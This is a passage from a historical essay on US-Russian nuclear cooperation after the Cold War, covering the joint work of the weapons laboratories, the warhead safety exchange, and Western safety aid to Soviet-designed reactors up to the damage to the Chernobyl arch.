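The programme's size also limited how much Russian money it could have freed for new weapons. CTR's $5.1 billion over twelve years comes to $425 million a year for all seven countries, and Russia would certainly not have paid for everything the programme did. The aid probably freed some money, and more of it after 2000, when the Russian economy recovered and Moscow could have paid for more of the work itself. In the 1990s, without American aid, the work would more likely have waited, leaving warheads and bomb material in poorly protected places. For those years the programme looks like a good bargain, even if a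 little of the money it saved Russia went into the Topol-M missile.

### Why the equipment stayed outside the warhead

In February 1992 the United States offered help in seven areas, none of which involved changing anything inside a warhead: armoured blankets, emergency equipment, railcars, containers, a storage building, a material accounting system, and a way to dispose of uranium and plutonium.

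The United States could give Russia protective blankets for its warheads without either side revealing secrets. The first blankets came from US Army stocks in Europe, and Russian soldiers could wrap them around a warhead that no American had seen. Sandia's engineers needed only a railcar to work out how to improve one, but to improve a Russian warhead's switches they would have needed its circuit diagrams, and their advice would have drawn on restricted data about American warheads. Russia could also take a blanket or a fire detector apart to look for hidden devices, and it did inspect the equipment it received. It would have had much more reason to worry about a foreign part in a warhead's arming circuit.

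Cooperation became difficult over the containers, which had to fit parts from inside Russian warheads. Mikhailov wanted to use Russian drawings, and the Americans wanted to use their own. A joint committee of weapons designers chose the Russian design with some American changes. Under the agreement, Russia had to disclose only technical requirements, such as how much vibration a container must withstand and how much it could leak. American factories could then build the containers without being told what a Russian bomb part looked like.

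The objection about readiness also largely didn't apply to this kind of equipment, because most of it helped Russia take weapons out of service. The equipment kept some heat and bullets away from the warheads but did nothing else to make them less likely to go off in an accident. Discussing how to make the warheads themselves safer meant talking about design principles, which the two countries' weapons laboratories began to do under the 1994 agreement on warhead safety. The laboratories also took on accounting for nuclear material. The Pentagon's own project in that area had made almost no progress, and had spent less than 6 per cent of its money 15 months after the two governments signed a $10 million agreement.

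## American and Russian weapons laboratories working together

From 1992, American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories worked together directly instead of only through their governments. This lab-to-lab cooperation started with unclassified physics, then moved on to guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, and then to the safety of warheads, which Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) had mostly approached from the outside. The laboratories had far less money than the Pentagon, but in the mid-1990s they gained access to sites that American officials had failed to reach by negotiation.

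### The visits of February 1992

In December 1991 Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, asked the energy secretary, James Watkins, to let American weapons scientists work with Soviet ones, and Watkins agreed. Officials in Washington feared a "brain drain", in which unpaid Soviet scientists would sell their knowledge to countries that wanted a bomb. According to Talmadge's *Striking a Balance*, a 2005 study that draws on interviews with people on both sides, Hecker argued that scientists with interesting joint work would be less likely to sell what they knew.

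In February 1992 the directors of the two Russian design laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore. Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, went to Sarov and Snezhinsk, cities that Soviet maps omitted. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the first Soviet atomic bomb, met them at the airport in Sarov. Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) quotes him as saying, "I've been waiting forty years for this."

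Sandia's director did not make the trip because the invitation had come late and many in Congress already resented the laboratories for their part in missile defence, according to Roger Hagengruber, then a Sandia vice president, in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), a collection of participants' memories. The next year Hagengruber sent one man to Moscow on an exploratory visit, joking that a senior delegation would follow if the Russians let him come home.

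In Sarov the Russians showed their visitors three-dimensional calculations of implosions, the inward explosions that set off a bomb. Hecker told Phippen that he asked how they had done this on computers a thousand times worse than his own, and they answered that the Americans had grown lazy with their big machines, while the Russians had had to think. Hecker came home convinced that the Russians knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did. In *Science Collaboration*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, he concludes that his staff had to guard national security secrets but did not have to worry about giving away scientific knowledge.

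If Hecker was right, joint science could add little to Russian military power. But he badly wanted the collaboration, and three days of presentations chosen by the hosts are weak evidence about a whole weapons complex.

### Why physics came first

The scientists had drawn up a list of joint projects that included nuclear security. Watkins allowed only the pure science projects, because the two governments were already negotiating over nuclear security. His department gave permission but no money. The Russian government was worried about how much the Americans would learn. Physics that both sides had been publishing for years was the easiest work for either government to approve.

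The laboratories chose pulsed power, the release of a large amount of electrical energy in a very short time. Max Fowler of Los Alamos had followed the work of Alexander Pavlovskii, of Sarov, since 1965. The Soviet authorities kept Pavlovskii from attending two conferences, and the two men first met in 1982. By then Pavlovskii's results had so impressed the US Air Force that it had asked Los Alamos to copy one of his generators, and he later asked the Americans why they hadn't ordered one from him.

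A generator of this type uses explosive to squeeze a magnetic field:

1. Technicians set up a magnetic field inside a metal tube.
2. They detonate explosive packed around the tube, which drives the metal inward.
3. Because metal conducts electricity, most of the field cannot leak out in the few millionths of a second this takes.
4. Nearly the same amount of magnetic flux now runs through a much smaller area, so the field is stronger.

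If no magnetic flux leaks out of the tube, the field strength multiplied by the tube's cross-sectional area stays constant. Shrinking the tube's radius to a tenth cuts the area to a hundredth and makes the field a hundred times stronger. A starting field of 100,000 gauss would become 10 million gauss, about 20 million times the Earth's field. Fowler's group reported fields of 10 to 15 million gauss in 1960.

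Los Alamos and VNIIEF, the laboratory at Sarov, signed the first contract in October 1992 and ran their first joint experiment there in September 1993. They went on to carry out more than 25 series of experiments, and the joint work led to over 400 papers.

This work was unclassified but related to weapons. Designers of atomic bombs also have to crush metal evenly with explosive, which is why both laboratories were good at it. Lev Ryabev, a former deputy minister of atomic energy, told Hecker that the joint science gave Russia nothing it could apply directly to a warhead, but that it helped the scientists who looked after Russian weapons by keeping up the intellectual life of their institutes. The United States was therefore helping a little to keep a rival's weapons designers in practice.

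### One building in Moscow

While the physicists were running their experiments with explosives, the governments were making almost no progress on securing nuclear materials. In September 1993 the Pentagon and the Russian atomic ministry agreed to improve security at Elektrostal, a fuel factory, but only on a production line for low-enriched reactor fuel. The same site held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Russian negotiators repeatedly refused to include. A senior American official complained to Talmadge's sources that the diplomats had about one significant exchange every few months.

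In April 1994 Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, told Hecker to go ahead with his Russian colleagues and promised to find the money. The Russians got Moscow's approval by telephone over a weekend. In June Hecker signed contracts at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research centre in Moscow.

The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow kept highly enriched uranium in Building 116. For several years after the Cold War, only a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman protected it. By the end of 1994, American and Russian scientists had largely finished a model system of material protection, control and accounting there. All the laboratories' work on nuclear materials had cost less than $2 million by then.

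Alarms and barriers slow down intruders, and radiation detectors at the doors catch employees who try to carry nuclear material out. Accounting means weighing and measuring the material often and precisely enough to notice small losses. The engineer who stole uranium from the Luch institute in 1992 relied on poor accounting. A detector at the door might have stopped him, though a new fence would not have.

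In February 1995, experts from nuclear sites all over Russia came to see the system at the Kurchatov Institute. That spring, VNIIEF showed its own model to the atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov. He liked it so much that he had the whole display moved to his ministry in May, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. Rose Gottemoeller, who worked on Russia at the White House, recalled that the Americans had given up approaching the ministry when it began approaching them.

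### Sites that Americans could not enter

By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine sites, including the two weapons design centres. Russian law kept foreigners out of the most sensitive buildings, so the scientists replaced access with what they called "assurances". Russian officials certified in writing that the work was done, Russian institutes wrote technical reports on it, and the Americans received photographs and videotape of the equipment in use.

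This arrangement let the Americans pay for security in a building without learning what else was in it. It also gave them weaker proof than a visit would have, because a photograph of an installed camera does not show whether a guard is still watching the screen a year later.

The Russian scientists brought their own security service into the talks early, so that it would have less reason to veto the result. Hecker described the method as "you work your government, we'll work our government". The method depended on timing, and in 1995 American officials moved too soon. The laboratories had tentatively agreed to improve security at the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads, but the officials insisted on putting this plan into a report for the two presidents before the Russian scientists had persuaded their own side. Moscow removed the plan from the report, and the laboratories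 did not get back to the same point until the winter of 1997–98.

Work with the Russian navy grew out of the Kurchatov contract and was even more secretive. Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, writes that Russian admirals let a few Americans into naval sites on condition that they keep quiet. Byron Gardner, who led the upgrades, said his team could not tell even colleagues at the American laboratories what it was doing. The team protected the information as if it were classified, although it was not.

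Talmadge concludes that the laboratories outperformed the diplomats. The government-to-government programme started work at 17 more sites in the mid-1990s, but most of them held little material. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the laboratories had mainly taken on defence sites and the government programme mainly civilian ones. The Kurchatov Institute was also an easy place to start, since it did not answer to Mikhailov's ministry. Sarov is better evidence for her view, because it did answer to the ministry and was one of the most secret places in Russia, yet work began there within two months of the contracts.

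The US Energy Department spent roughly $4 billion on this work over twenty years, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The two countries improved security at hundreds of locations holding hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and enriched uranium, and about 10,000 people took training courses. Hecker has put the Soviet stock of such material at more than a thousand tonnes. Progress was slower than the early successes had suggested. Talmadge wrote in 2005, thirteen years into the work, that less than half of the vulnerable material had adequate protection. She blamed growing bureaucratic control in both capitals. Russia itself paid for a good part of the later improvements.

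### Jobs for scientists and plutonium in a mountain

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to counter the brain drain by paying weapons scientists for civilian research. Ryabev vetted its projects for Russia and said he could tell at once which ones were too sensitive. American laboratory scientists thought Washington worried too much about emigration. *Nuclear Experts*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, sets out their view that most of the weapons scientists were staying and that the larger problem was the safety and security of the complex they ran.

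At Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the Russians had to give up secrets of their own. Soviet experiments in tunnels under Degelen Mountain had left plutonium behind, and Russia abandoned the test site after Kazakhstan became independent. *Plutonium Mountain*, by Eben Harrell and David Hoffman, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2013, reconstructs the story. When Hecker visited in 1998, scavengers were digging for copper cable near the tunnels. He photographed their trenches and showed the pictures to Russian colleagues who had assumed nobody could reach the plutonium.

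Kazakhstan controlled the land and the United States had the money, but only the Russians knew which tunnels contained plutonium and in what form. Those details could reveal what the Soviet experiments had been for, so Russia released them a little at a time. Workers then sealed the plutonium in with concrete. By the time the three countries finished in 2012, the United States had spent about $150 million, and they had secured enough plutonium for a dozen or more bombs. They kept most of the operation secret for fear of attracting thieves.

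American engineers can usually advise a rival on safety without knowing its secrets, if the rival is willing to apply the advice itself. This wasn't possible at Degelen, because sealing the tunnels there required knowing which ones to seal.

### Talking about the safety of warheads

In December 1992 Rady Ilkaev, the deputy scientific director of VNIIEF, took some Americans aside at a meeting in Los Alamos and proposed unclassified talks on the safety of warheads themselves. He was thinking of Chernobyl. Russian weapons scientists believed that Soviet reactor designers had made mistakes partly because they were cut off from foreign colleagues. Ilkaev also thought the Americans were ahead in technical safety devices.

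Russia was also about to dismantle warheads on a large scale. A warhead is most hazardous when engineers take it apart, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article by Hecker and Paul White of Los Alamos in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, republished by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). As a warhead ages, the metal corrodes, the explosive can become more sensitive, and parts change shape. Some of the warheads coming back to Russia were past their certified lifetime.

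White passed the proposal to Washington and heard nothing. Hagengruber then set aside $1 million from Sandia's weapons budget, and the laboratories began holding seminars with the State Department's permission. At a planning meeting in Ekaterinburg in July 1993, a Russian asked White what to do "when you can no longer count on people" to obey the rules, a problem that no switch or lock fully solves. By the end of September the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in all.

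Four symposia followed between October 1993 and March 1994. The scientists discussed how to calculate nuclear risk and how a complicated machine responds to abnormal conditions such as a fire. Rodion Voznyuk of the Snezhinsk laboratory told Hecker that these meetings mattered because Russian security officers could see that the scientists talked without breaking any rules.

The Russians produced a draft agreement that October. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange on 16 December 1994, and it came into force the following June. Under a joint steering committee, three working groups each had an American and a Russian chairman:

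- Los Alamos and VNIIEF led the work on dismantling warheads safely.
- Sandia and VNIIA, the Moscow institute for arming equipment, dealt with storage and transport.
- Livermore and VNIITF, the Snezhinsk laboratory, dealt with accidents and the handling of sensitive information.

The group on storage and transport moved fastest. German Smirnov, its Russian chairman, said this was because its subject was the least sensitive. Dismantlement had been Ilkaev's original concern, but the two sides did not hold a workshop on it until June 2000, more than seven years after he raised it.

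At that workshop, in Sarov, Livermore scientists explained how they removed explosive that had stuck to other parts of a warhead. Engineers had been doing this mechanically, but the Americans dissolved the explosive with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common industrial solvent. A Russian stood up and said, "you have just given us a gift!" It is a good example of safety advice that a country can share without losing much, since a solvent for taking old warheads apart is not much use to someone who wants to build a better one.

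The exchange also covered lightning, insider threats and wildfires near nuclear sites. The fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov visited each other, and both later had to fight fires close to their laboratories. In ten years the two sides completed more than 100 projects. Hecker and White cite a Russian safety expert who said the exchange led his country to adopt new federal regulations on weapon safety and emergency response. This claim comes from a participant, but it is one of the few that the exchange changed how Russia handled its weapons.

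Scientists on both sides constantly had to decide what they could say. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF described three categories: information the two sides could never exchange, information for American and Russian specialists only, and information for anyone. Much of the exchange fell into the second category. When Arkady Brish, a senior Russian designer, went to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him he could explain the general approach but not the details.

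Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director at Snezhinsk, recalled that before the 1988 experiment the Soviet side struggled at first to explain what it feared American cables would pick up, because the objection itself could reveal sensitive information.

### Testing each other's monitors

The most practical product of the exchange was a way to monitor warheads in their containers. Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies developed the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), which tracked the condition of a warhead in storage or on a truck. Sandia had meanwhile built its own system, called T-1.

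Each side sent its monitoring system to the other. VNIIA tested the American one in Moscow, Sandia tested the Russian one in New Mexico, and both labs found that the systems worked and did much the same job. They could test the systems thoroughly without discussing the details of their warheads. An engineer can check whether a foreign monitor records reliably and raises an alarm without seeing a real warhead, and without knowing the codes that protect the equipment in service or the limits beyond which a warhead would stop working.

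Russia could in principle have bought T-1 if it worked, but Russian officers would have had good reason to refuse to attach American electronics to a warhead container. A device that transmits a warhead's condition to its owner might also transmit its location to someone else. The officers could inspect a foreign monitor for hidden parts, but they could be much surer of one that Russians had designed and built. Russian engineers could also repair their own system after American funding ended.

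The next project, called TOBOS from the Russian for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems", took AMIS to the military. The 12th Main Directorate, which looks after Russia's nuclear weapons, offered a defence ministry research centre near St Petersburg as the test site. There, engineers tested versions for storage sites, trucks and trains. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA told Hecker that the ministry later used some of the technology at its own facilities.

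TOBOS may have been the only part of the exchange in which both countries' military agencies were active. That probably explains its success, because laboratory scientists can improve a monitor but need the military to install it beside a warhead. The number of Russian warheads fitted with such monitors is not public.

### Supercomputers and other disappointments

In 1995 the two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. At a meeting in London that December, an American official asked Ryabev what worried him most about looking after Russian weapons without testing them. He answered, "People." As small changes accumulated in ageing warheads, younger engineers with no experience of testing might misjudge which ones were dangerous.

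In March 1996, President Clinton responded with a directive that made it American policy to help keep both countries' weapons scientists competent. He hoped this would make Russia more willing to accept the ban. The directive also committed the United States, in effect, to helping a former enemy keep a reliable arsenal, which goes well beyond preventing accidents.

After a meeting between Mikhailov and Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, the Russians had the impression that they would get modern high-speed computers. American export rules forbade the transfer, and the State and Commerce departments would not give way. Jerry Freedman, who handled the cooperation in Washington, said this remained a sore point for years.

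Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who took part in the pulsed-power experiments, made a broader version of this complaint early in the Obama administration. He argued that Washington had repeatedly rebuffed Russian proposals for joint science and broken promises to expand it. He cited five successful workshops on computation between 1992 and 1997, which stopped when an American official barred the use of his programme's money for them. Nobody gave the Russians an explanation they understood. The leaders of the Russian laboratories also oversaw the security programmes that Washington cared about, and Lindemuth thought the rebuffs might have made them less willing to help there. He thought the rebuffs might even contribute to a Russian return to nuclear testing.

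Other participants support part of this. Yuri Barmakov, who ran VNIIA, admitted that curiosity and money drew his institute in at first. By the early 2000s the institute was better off and wanted scientific work, but the American side was slowing down. Hecker describes a similar mismatch, in which each government treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favour.

Washington did, however, have a reasonable case for withholding the computers. Without tests, designers rely on computers to judge whether a changed warhead will work, so a faster machine would have helped Russia design weapons as well as maintain them. Washington's mistake was letting Mikhailov believe he was getting one. Lindemuth's larger claim is harder to check, because Russia had other reasons to become less cooperative, including a tougher security service and an economy that no longer needed the contracts. Lindemuth also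 had a stake, as one of the scientists whose projects lost support.

Some Americans blamed their own side for different reasons. Hagengruber complained that companies and former officials tried to profit from the work, and that a stream of visitors on "nuclear tourism" made the Russian security service more suspicious. Several of his Sandia colleagues thought the warhead exchange had taken on too much. After the September 2001 attacks, the exchange added more than 36 counterterrorism projects, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*.

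A more serious problem came with the 2000 renewal, when the governments added warhead dismantlement in deliberately ambiguous wording. The laboratories began to study how one country could prove to another that it had taken a warhead apart. This is arms control rather than safety, and it quickly leads to questions about what is inside the warhead. Voznyuk said it was hard to keep such discussions general, and the Russian authorities rejected some of the work. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the two governments' monitoring arrangements still left out warhead facilities, although the joint work had laid the technical groundwork. The governments never used the new methods.

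In 2003 Russian officials told the laboratories not to sign new contracts. The agreement lapsed in 2005 amid disputes over liability for accidents and other issues, and the last projects ended by 2009.

### Did the laboratories avert a disaster?

In the early 1990s, Hecker was "almost certain" that there would be an accident while Russia was dismantling its warheads. No such accident became known, and very few Russian scientists went abroad to build bombs. Hecker gives cooperation much of the credit. He answers "a resounding, 'No!'" when Americans ask whether it would have been better to leave Russia to its own troubles.

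The absence of a nuclear disaster in Russia is only weak evidence that the laboratories' help worked, and nobody can rerun the 1990s without that help to check. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a disaster was 2 per cent a year without help and 1 per cent with it. Over twenty years, the chance of avoiding a disaster would be about 67 per cent without help and 82 per cent with it. The help would have been very valuable, cutting the chance of a disaster from about 33 per cent to 18, but Russia would probably have avoided one either way.

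The timing also counts against giving the laboratories too much credit. They had barely started working on nuclear materials during the most chaotic years, 1992 to 1994. In 2005 more than half the vulnerable material still lacked adequate protection, yet as far as anyone knows, no one built a bomb from it. Hecker himself gives a lot of credit to the patriotism of Russian scientists, who stayed at their posts through terrible economic conditions. Russian weapons scientists also told the Americans that their own safety rules for bombs had always been much stricter than those for reactors.

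However, some thefts may have gone unrecorded in the early years, because a Russian institute might not have noticed missing material before the new accounting systems were in place.

The evidence from individual sites is stronger than the evidence from Russia as a whole. Highly enriched uranium that sat behind a broken fence in Moscow in 1993 was harder to steal by 1995, and the people who improved its security could show what they had done. The Russian regulations and the solvent for old explosive are smaller gains of the same sort. These gains justify the cost of the early work, even if Russia would have avoided a catastrophe that decade anyway.

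## Western help for Soviet-designed reactors after Chernobyl

An explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Radioactive material spread over Eastern Europe and Scandinavia, so governments far from the plant had reason to worry about other Soviet-designed reactors. From the early 1990s they paid to make those reactors safer. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000) put the total at about $1.9 billion by November 1999, with 71 per cent going to Russia and Ukraine.

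Reactor engineers in the former Soviet bloc faced far fewer restrictions on foreign contacts than Russian weapons scientists did. But Western donors wanted the worst reactors to run safely for a few years and then close, while most of the owners wanted to keep them running.

### What was wrong with the reactors

In 2000, 59 Soviet-designed power reactors were running in eight countries. Western experts generally agreed that 25 of them fell well below international standards and that bringing them up to standard would cost too much. Fourteen were RBMKs, the Chernobyl type. The other eleven were VVER-440/230s, the oldest Soviet pressurised-water model still in service.

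The RBMK's worst fault lay in its physics. A power reactor of this kind needs slow neutrons to keep its chain reaction going. In most Western reactors water slows the neutrons and also carries away the heat, so the reaction dies down if the water boils off. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons, and the water mostly cools the fuel and absorbs some neutrons. At low power this could produce a runaway:

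1. The power rises, and more of the cooling water turns to steam.
2. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does.
3. The spare neutrons split more uranium, so the power rises again.

When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, graphite sections at the ends of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction as the rods went in. After the accident, Soviet engineers reduced the design's faults by changing the fuel and the rods and adding neutron absorbers.

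The VVER-440/230 used water to slow its neutrons, so it didn't have this feedback. Its designers provided emergency cooling for a small leak but not for the rupture of a main pipe. Neither type had a containment structure, the steel-lined concrete dome that holds in radioactive material after a severe accident, and adding one to an old plant was impractical.

Other faults were cheap to fix, such as wooden doors where plants needed fire-resistant ones. More than 100 fires broke out in Soviet nuclear plants between 1980 and 1988. Soviet designers had also relied on operators to prevent accidents, while Western designers preferred automatic systems. This made training especially important, but staff at the Khmelnytskyi plant in Ukraine had learned their jobs entirely from books until the United States supplied a replica control room in 1998.

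### Why the owners let foreigners in

Two years after the accident, Eastern bloc countries asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine their reactors, according to RFE/RL (2000). A weapons state would be very unlikely to request an inspection of its warheads. Power stations were easier to open to outsiders because countries sell reactors abroad and engineers publish a great deal about how reactors work. An American could visit a Ukrainian control room and discuss its faults without being exposed to restricted data. At the Mayak plutonium store, by contrast, even a radiation reading could reveal secret information.

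The owners also needed the help. Most experts on these reactors worked in Russia, and after 1991 the Russian design institutes' relations with plants in the other new states worsened. Plants were short of spare parts and cash. Ukraine's chief nuclear regulator said his staff earned $40 to $80 a month.

Some obstacles remained despite this openness. Western companies feared lawsuits if a reactor they had worked on later had an accident. The Moscow Times' *EBRD Offers Safety Loan* reported that Russia had agreed to exempt them from responsibility, much as it had exempted American contractors under CTR. In January 1999 the United States imposed sanctions on the institute that had designed the RBMK, accusing it of giving sensitive help to Iran. The sanctions stopped about $2 million of American reactor safety contracts with the institute.

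### The funds and what they bought

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a programme in July 1992. It called for better operation, quick technical repairs and stronger regulators, with replacement of the worst reactors to follow. It set no closing dates and did not make the aid depend on closure. The money and advice went through several channels:

| Channel | Started | Run by | Main use |
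|---|---|---|---|
| World Association of Nuclear Operators | 1989 | Plant operators | Visits between plants, technical advice |
| PHARE nuclear safety programme | 1990–91 | European Commission | Bulgaria, Lithuania and central Europe |
| TACIS nuclear safety programme | Early 1990s | European Commission | Russia, Ukraine, Armenia and Kazakhstan |
| Lisbon Initiative | 1992 | US government | Training, simulators, fire safety, regulators |
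| Nuclear Safety Account | 1993 | European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) | Urgent equipment |

Of these, only the Nuclear Safety Account tied grants to reactor closures. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Ukraine accepted its money on the understanding that they would shut their high-risk reactors under certain conditions, while Russia agreed only to new licensing procedures.

The operators' association worked differently because its members ran reactors themselves. They set it up in response to Chernobyl, knowing that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. On exchange visits, shift engineers from Soviet-designed plants could watch Western crews at work and ask questions they might not ask a government inspector. The association also sent experts to help the high-risk plant in Bulgaria.

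One of the more useful transfers was a new kind of emergency instruction, which tells operators how to stabilise the reactor by responding to their instrument readings, before they work out what has gone wrong. A shift supervisor at Chernobyl told GAO that the new instructions had made operators think about safety in their daily work. At Khmelnytskyi, staff trained on the American simulator handled an incident without shutting the plant down, which by their estimate saved $600,000 in electricity sales. The simulator had made the plant safer and more profitable, which gave the owners another reason to keep it open.

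### Kozloduy's promise to close

Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant had six reactors, four of them VVER-440/230s. In 1993 Bulgaria agreed to close those four in stages by 1998 in return for a $28 million equipment grant from the Nuclear Safety Account. The agreement assumed that Bulgaria would have adequate replacement energy by then. Bulgaria never found the money for it, and all four reactors were still running at the end of 1998.

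By 1999 a senior Bulgarian safety official was saying that the country's first two reactors would close in 2004 or 2005 because their design faults could never be fixed. Bulgaria closed them sooner because it wanted to join the European Union, which required applicants to commit to closing such reactors. It shut the first pair at the turn of 2003 and the second pair in 2006, just before it became a member. According to the Bulgarian news site Novinite, decommissioning is due to finish in 2030.

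The 1993 grant came to $7 million per reactor. By the end of 2010, the EU had committed €2.85 billion to decommissioning eight reactors in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Elektor's *Auditors criticise decommissioning of nuclear reactors in Eastern Europe*. This was about €356 million per reactor, excluding the cost of lost electricity. An EBRD official admitted to GAO that the bank's grants were too small to determine whether a country closed a plant.

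Lithuania's promise had a different loophole. In 1994 the country agreed to shut down one of its two RBMKs at Ignalina by mid-1998 unless its own safety authority granted a new licence, and the authority granted one. Ignalina produced 83 per cent of Lithuania's electricity in 1997. According to the EBRD's *Ignalina photo gallery*, the reactors closed in 2004 and 2009, again under the terms of joining the EU.

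### Did safety money keep the reactors running?

Experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the International Atomic Energy Agency told GAO that the aid had encouraged owners to keep operating reactors with built-in flaws. In May 1999 Russia's economy minister wrote to thank the donors for helping his country modernise its plants, including those the donors wanted closed. The American official in charge of the policy replied that the aid was never meant to extend the lives of these reactors. She conceded that the owners had never accepted this view, and that the donors had recognised the danger only after the aid began.

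Donors tried to pay for safety without extending the reactors' operating lives, but many replacement parts do both. In June 1999 the US Energy Department refused to replace a main steam isolation valve at a Russian VVER-440/230 because the work could prolong the plant's operation. The refusal meant giving up a safety improvement, since such a valve limits the damage when a steam pipe breaks.

This is the readiness objection to weapon locks, applied to extra years of reactor operation instead of extra days of deployment. Bulgaria had promised to shut down two pairs of reactors at Kozloduy within five years, but ran them for roughly nine and thirteen years respectively. Even if Western help had caused the whole delay, it would have reduced the total risk if it cut the yearly risk by more than about 44 per cent for the first pair and 62 per cent for the second.

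Nobody knows whether Western help made the reactors safer. The plants had only recently begun keeping standard safety records, so there was no baseline for comparison. Some owners offered calculated accident probabilities instead. Lithuania did this for an Ignalina reactor at a conference in Vienna in 1999. Several American experts thought its presentation misleading, because such figures can vary widely with the data and methods used to calculate them.

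The best evidence for critics who say Western aid kept unsafe reactors running comes from Chernobyl itself. Ukraine shut one of the surviving reactors there in 1996 because it could not afford to replace worn-out components, and a donor who had paid for them would probably have kept it going. But waiting for parts to wear out is a dangerous way to close a reactor, and most owners had stronger reasons than aid to keep theirs running. They needed the electricity and heat, and each plant employed thousands of people with nowhere else to work. Russia received the most aid and did not shut its first full-size RBMK until 2018. Bulgaria and Lithuania received much less and closed reactors sooner because they wanted to join the EU. Aid probably prolonged some reactors' lives a little, but it seems to have had only a minor influence on closures in either direction.

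Armenia is a harder case for the donors. It closed its nuclear plant in 1989 after an earthquake, then restarted one reactor in 1995 because it lacked other energy. In 2008 the European Commission concluded that the reactor could never fully meet international standards and sought its closure. Yet between 2014 and 2024 the Commission allocated more than €15 million to further upgrades and to repeated extensions of the reactor's life, most recently to 2031. The European Court of Auditors' *International nuclear safety cooperation* (2026) found that this funding in effect contradicted the Commission's aim of closing the reactor, but credited the work with reducing the risk of a radioactive release.

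### The auditors and the consultants

The same court had examined the early programmes in two reports, the first of which dealt with Ukraine. According to the European Parliament's *TACIS subsidies allocated to Ukraine* (1997), the court concluded that the Commission had not found even one full-time expert to monitor its nuclear work there and had favoured supplying equipment over improving how the plants were run.

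The second report, in November 1998, covered PHARE and TACIS together and was much harsher. Nuclear Engineering International's *EU's eastern safety work attacked* lists the main charges. The Commission had spent less than half of the 850 million ecus allocated (the ecu preceded the euro). It had awarded about a third of the technical assistance, worth 192 million ecus, without competitive tenders. Some Western consultants had charged for Western experts and then employed East Europeans, whose fees were about a fifteenth as high. The court's president said that at the end of 1997 it was impossible to judge whether safety had improved at all. WISE (1998), an anti-nuclear group, also quoted the finding that the Commission had no agreement with Russia on which reactors would close.

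The Commission answered that the court had started from a false premise, because the donors had only undertaken to help the owners bring the reactors up to international standards, not to do it themselves. CORDIS's *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety* reports the Commission's figures: closing or modernising 65 reactors would cost 50 to 60 billion, and the aid came to about 100 million a year. At that rate the job would have taken at least 500 years. The Commission's argument is a fair defence against the charge that the reactors were still unsafe, but it doesn't excuse the missing tenders or the failure to measure results. The Commission accepted that it had been slow and had lost too many staff.

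The British government partly agreed with the auditors. A minister complained in Hansard (1999) that the Commission had not clearly separated projects at reactors due to close from projects at newer ones. Greenpeace wanted to stop the safety aid and spend the money on closing the reactors.

Western firms benefited commercially from the aid, largely because of the spending rules. PHARE and TACIS strictly limited investment in physical plant, so most of the money went to Western firms for expert advice. The Greens in the European Parliament suspected the Commission of promoting nuclear power in the East while it declined in the West. American companies benefited too, since the Energy Department hired more than 90 commercial organisations. By September 1999 the American programme had spent over $50 million on its own management and about $15 million on fire safety, while Ukrainian plants still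 needed some 2,000 fire doors.

### Closing Chernobyl and covering the ruins

After the accident, Chernobyl's other three reactors resumed operation. In 1995 Ukraine promised the G7 that it would close the plant by 2000. About $2.3 billion in loans and grants was expected under the agreement, which Ukraine understood to include help with finishing two new reactors elsewhere. By late 1999 only one reactor was running, and a deputy energy minister was accusing the G7 of breaking its word. The plant's director opposed closure, which would put most of its 6,000 workers out of work. Because Chernobyl owed it money, the local fire department was also holding up permits for a heating plant that had to be ready before the closure.

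Ukraine shut Chernobyl's last reactor in December 2000. That month the EBRD's shareholders approved a loan for the two new reactors by 63.7 per cent to 7.8, with the rest abstaining, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The loan also required Ukraine to raise electricity prices and improve safety at its 13 operating reactors. Ukraine later rejected the terms and finished the new reactors without the loan.

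The ruined fourth reactor remained dangerous. Soviet workers had covered it within seven months with a concrete and metal shelter that rested partly on the wreckage. By the 1990s the shelter had holes and was at risk of collapse. In 1997 the G7, the Commission and Ukraine set up a fund to replace it. Because of the radiation, builders assembled a giant steel arch nearby and slid it over the old shelter in 2016. The arch was supposed to keep radioactive dust in and let workers dismantle the old shelter. Ukraine took charge of the arch in 2019. The project cost €2.2 billion, of which the EU paid about a fifth.

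On 14 February 2025 a Russian drone hit the arch and started a fire. The Ukrainian news digest *Відновлення конфайнменту ЧАЕС* (h.ua, 2026) reports damage to the outer and inner skins, the lifting gear, the ventilation and the power supply. In December 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, though its supporting structure was sound. Radiation stayed within normal limits. In the longer term, damp could corrode the steel.

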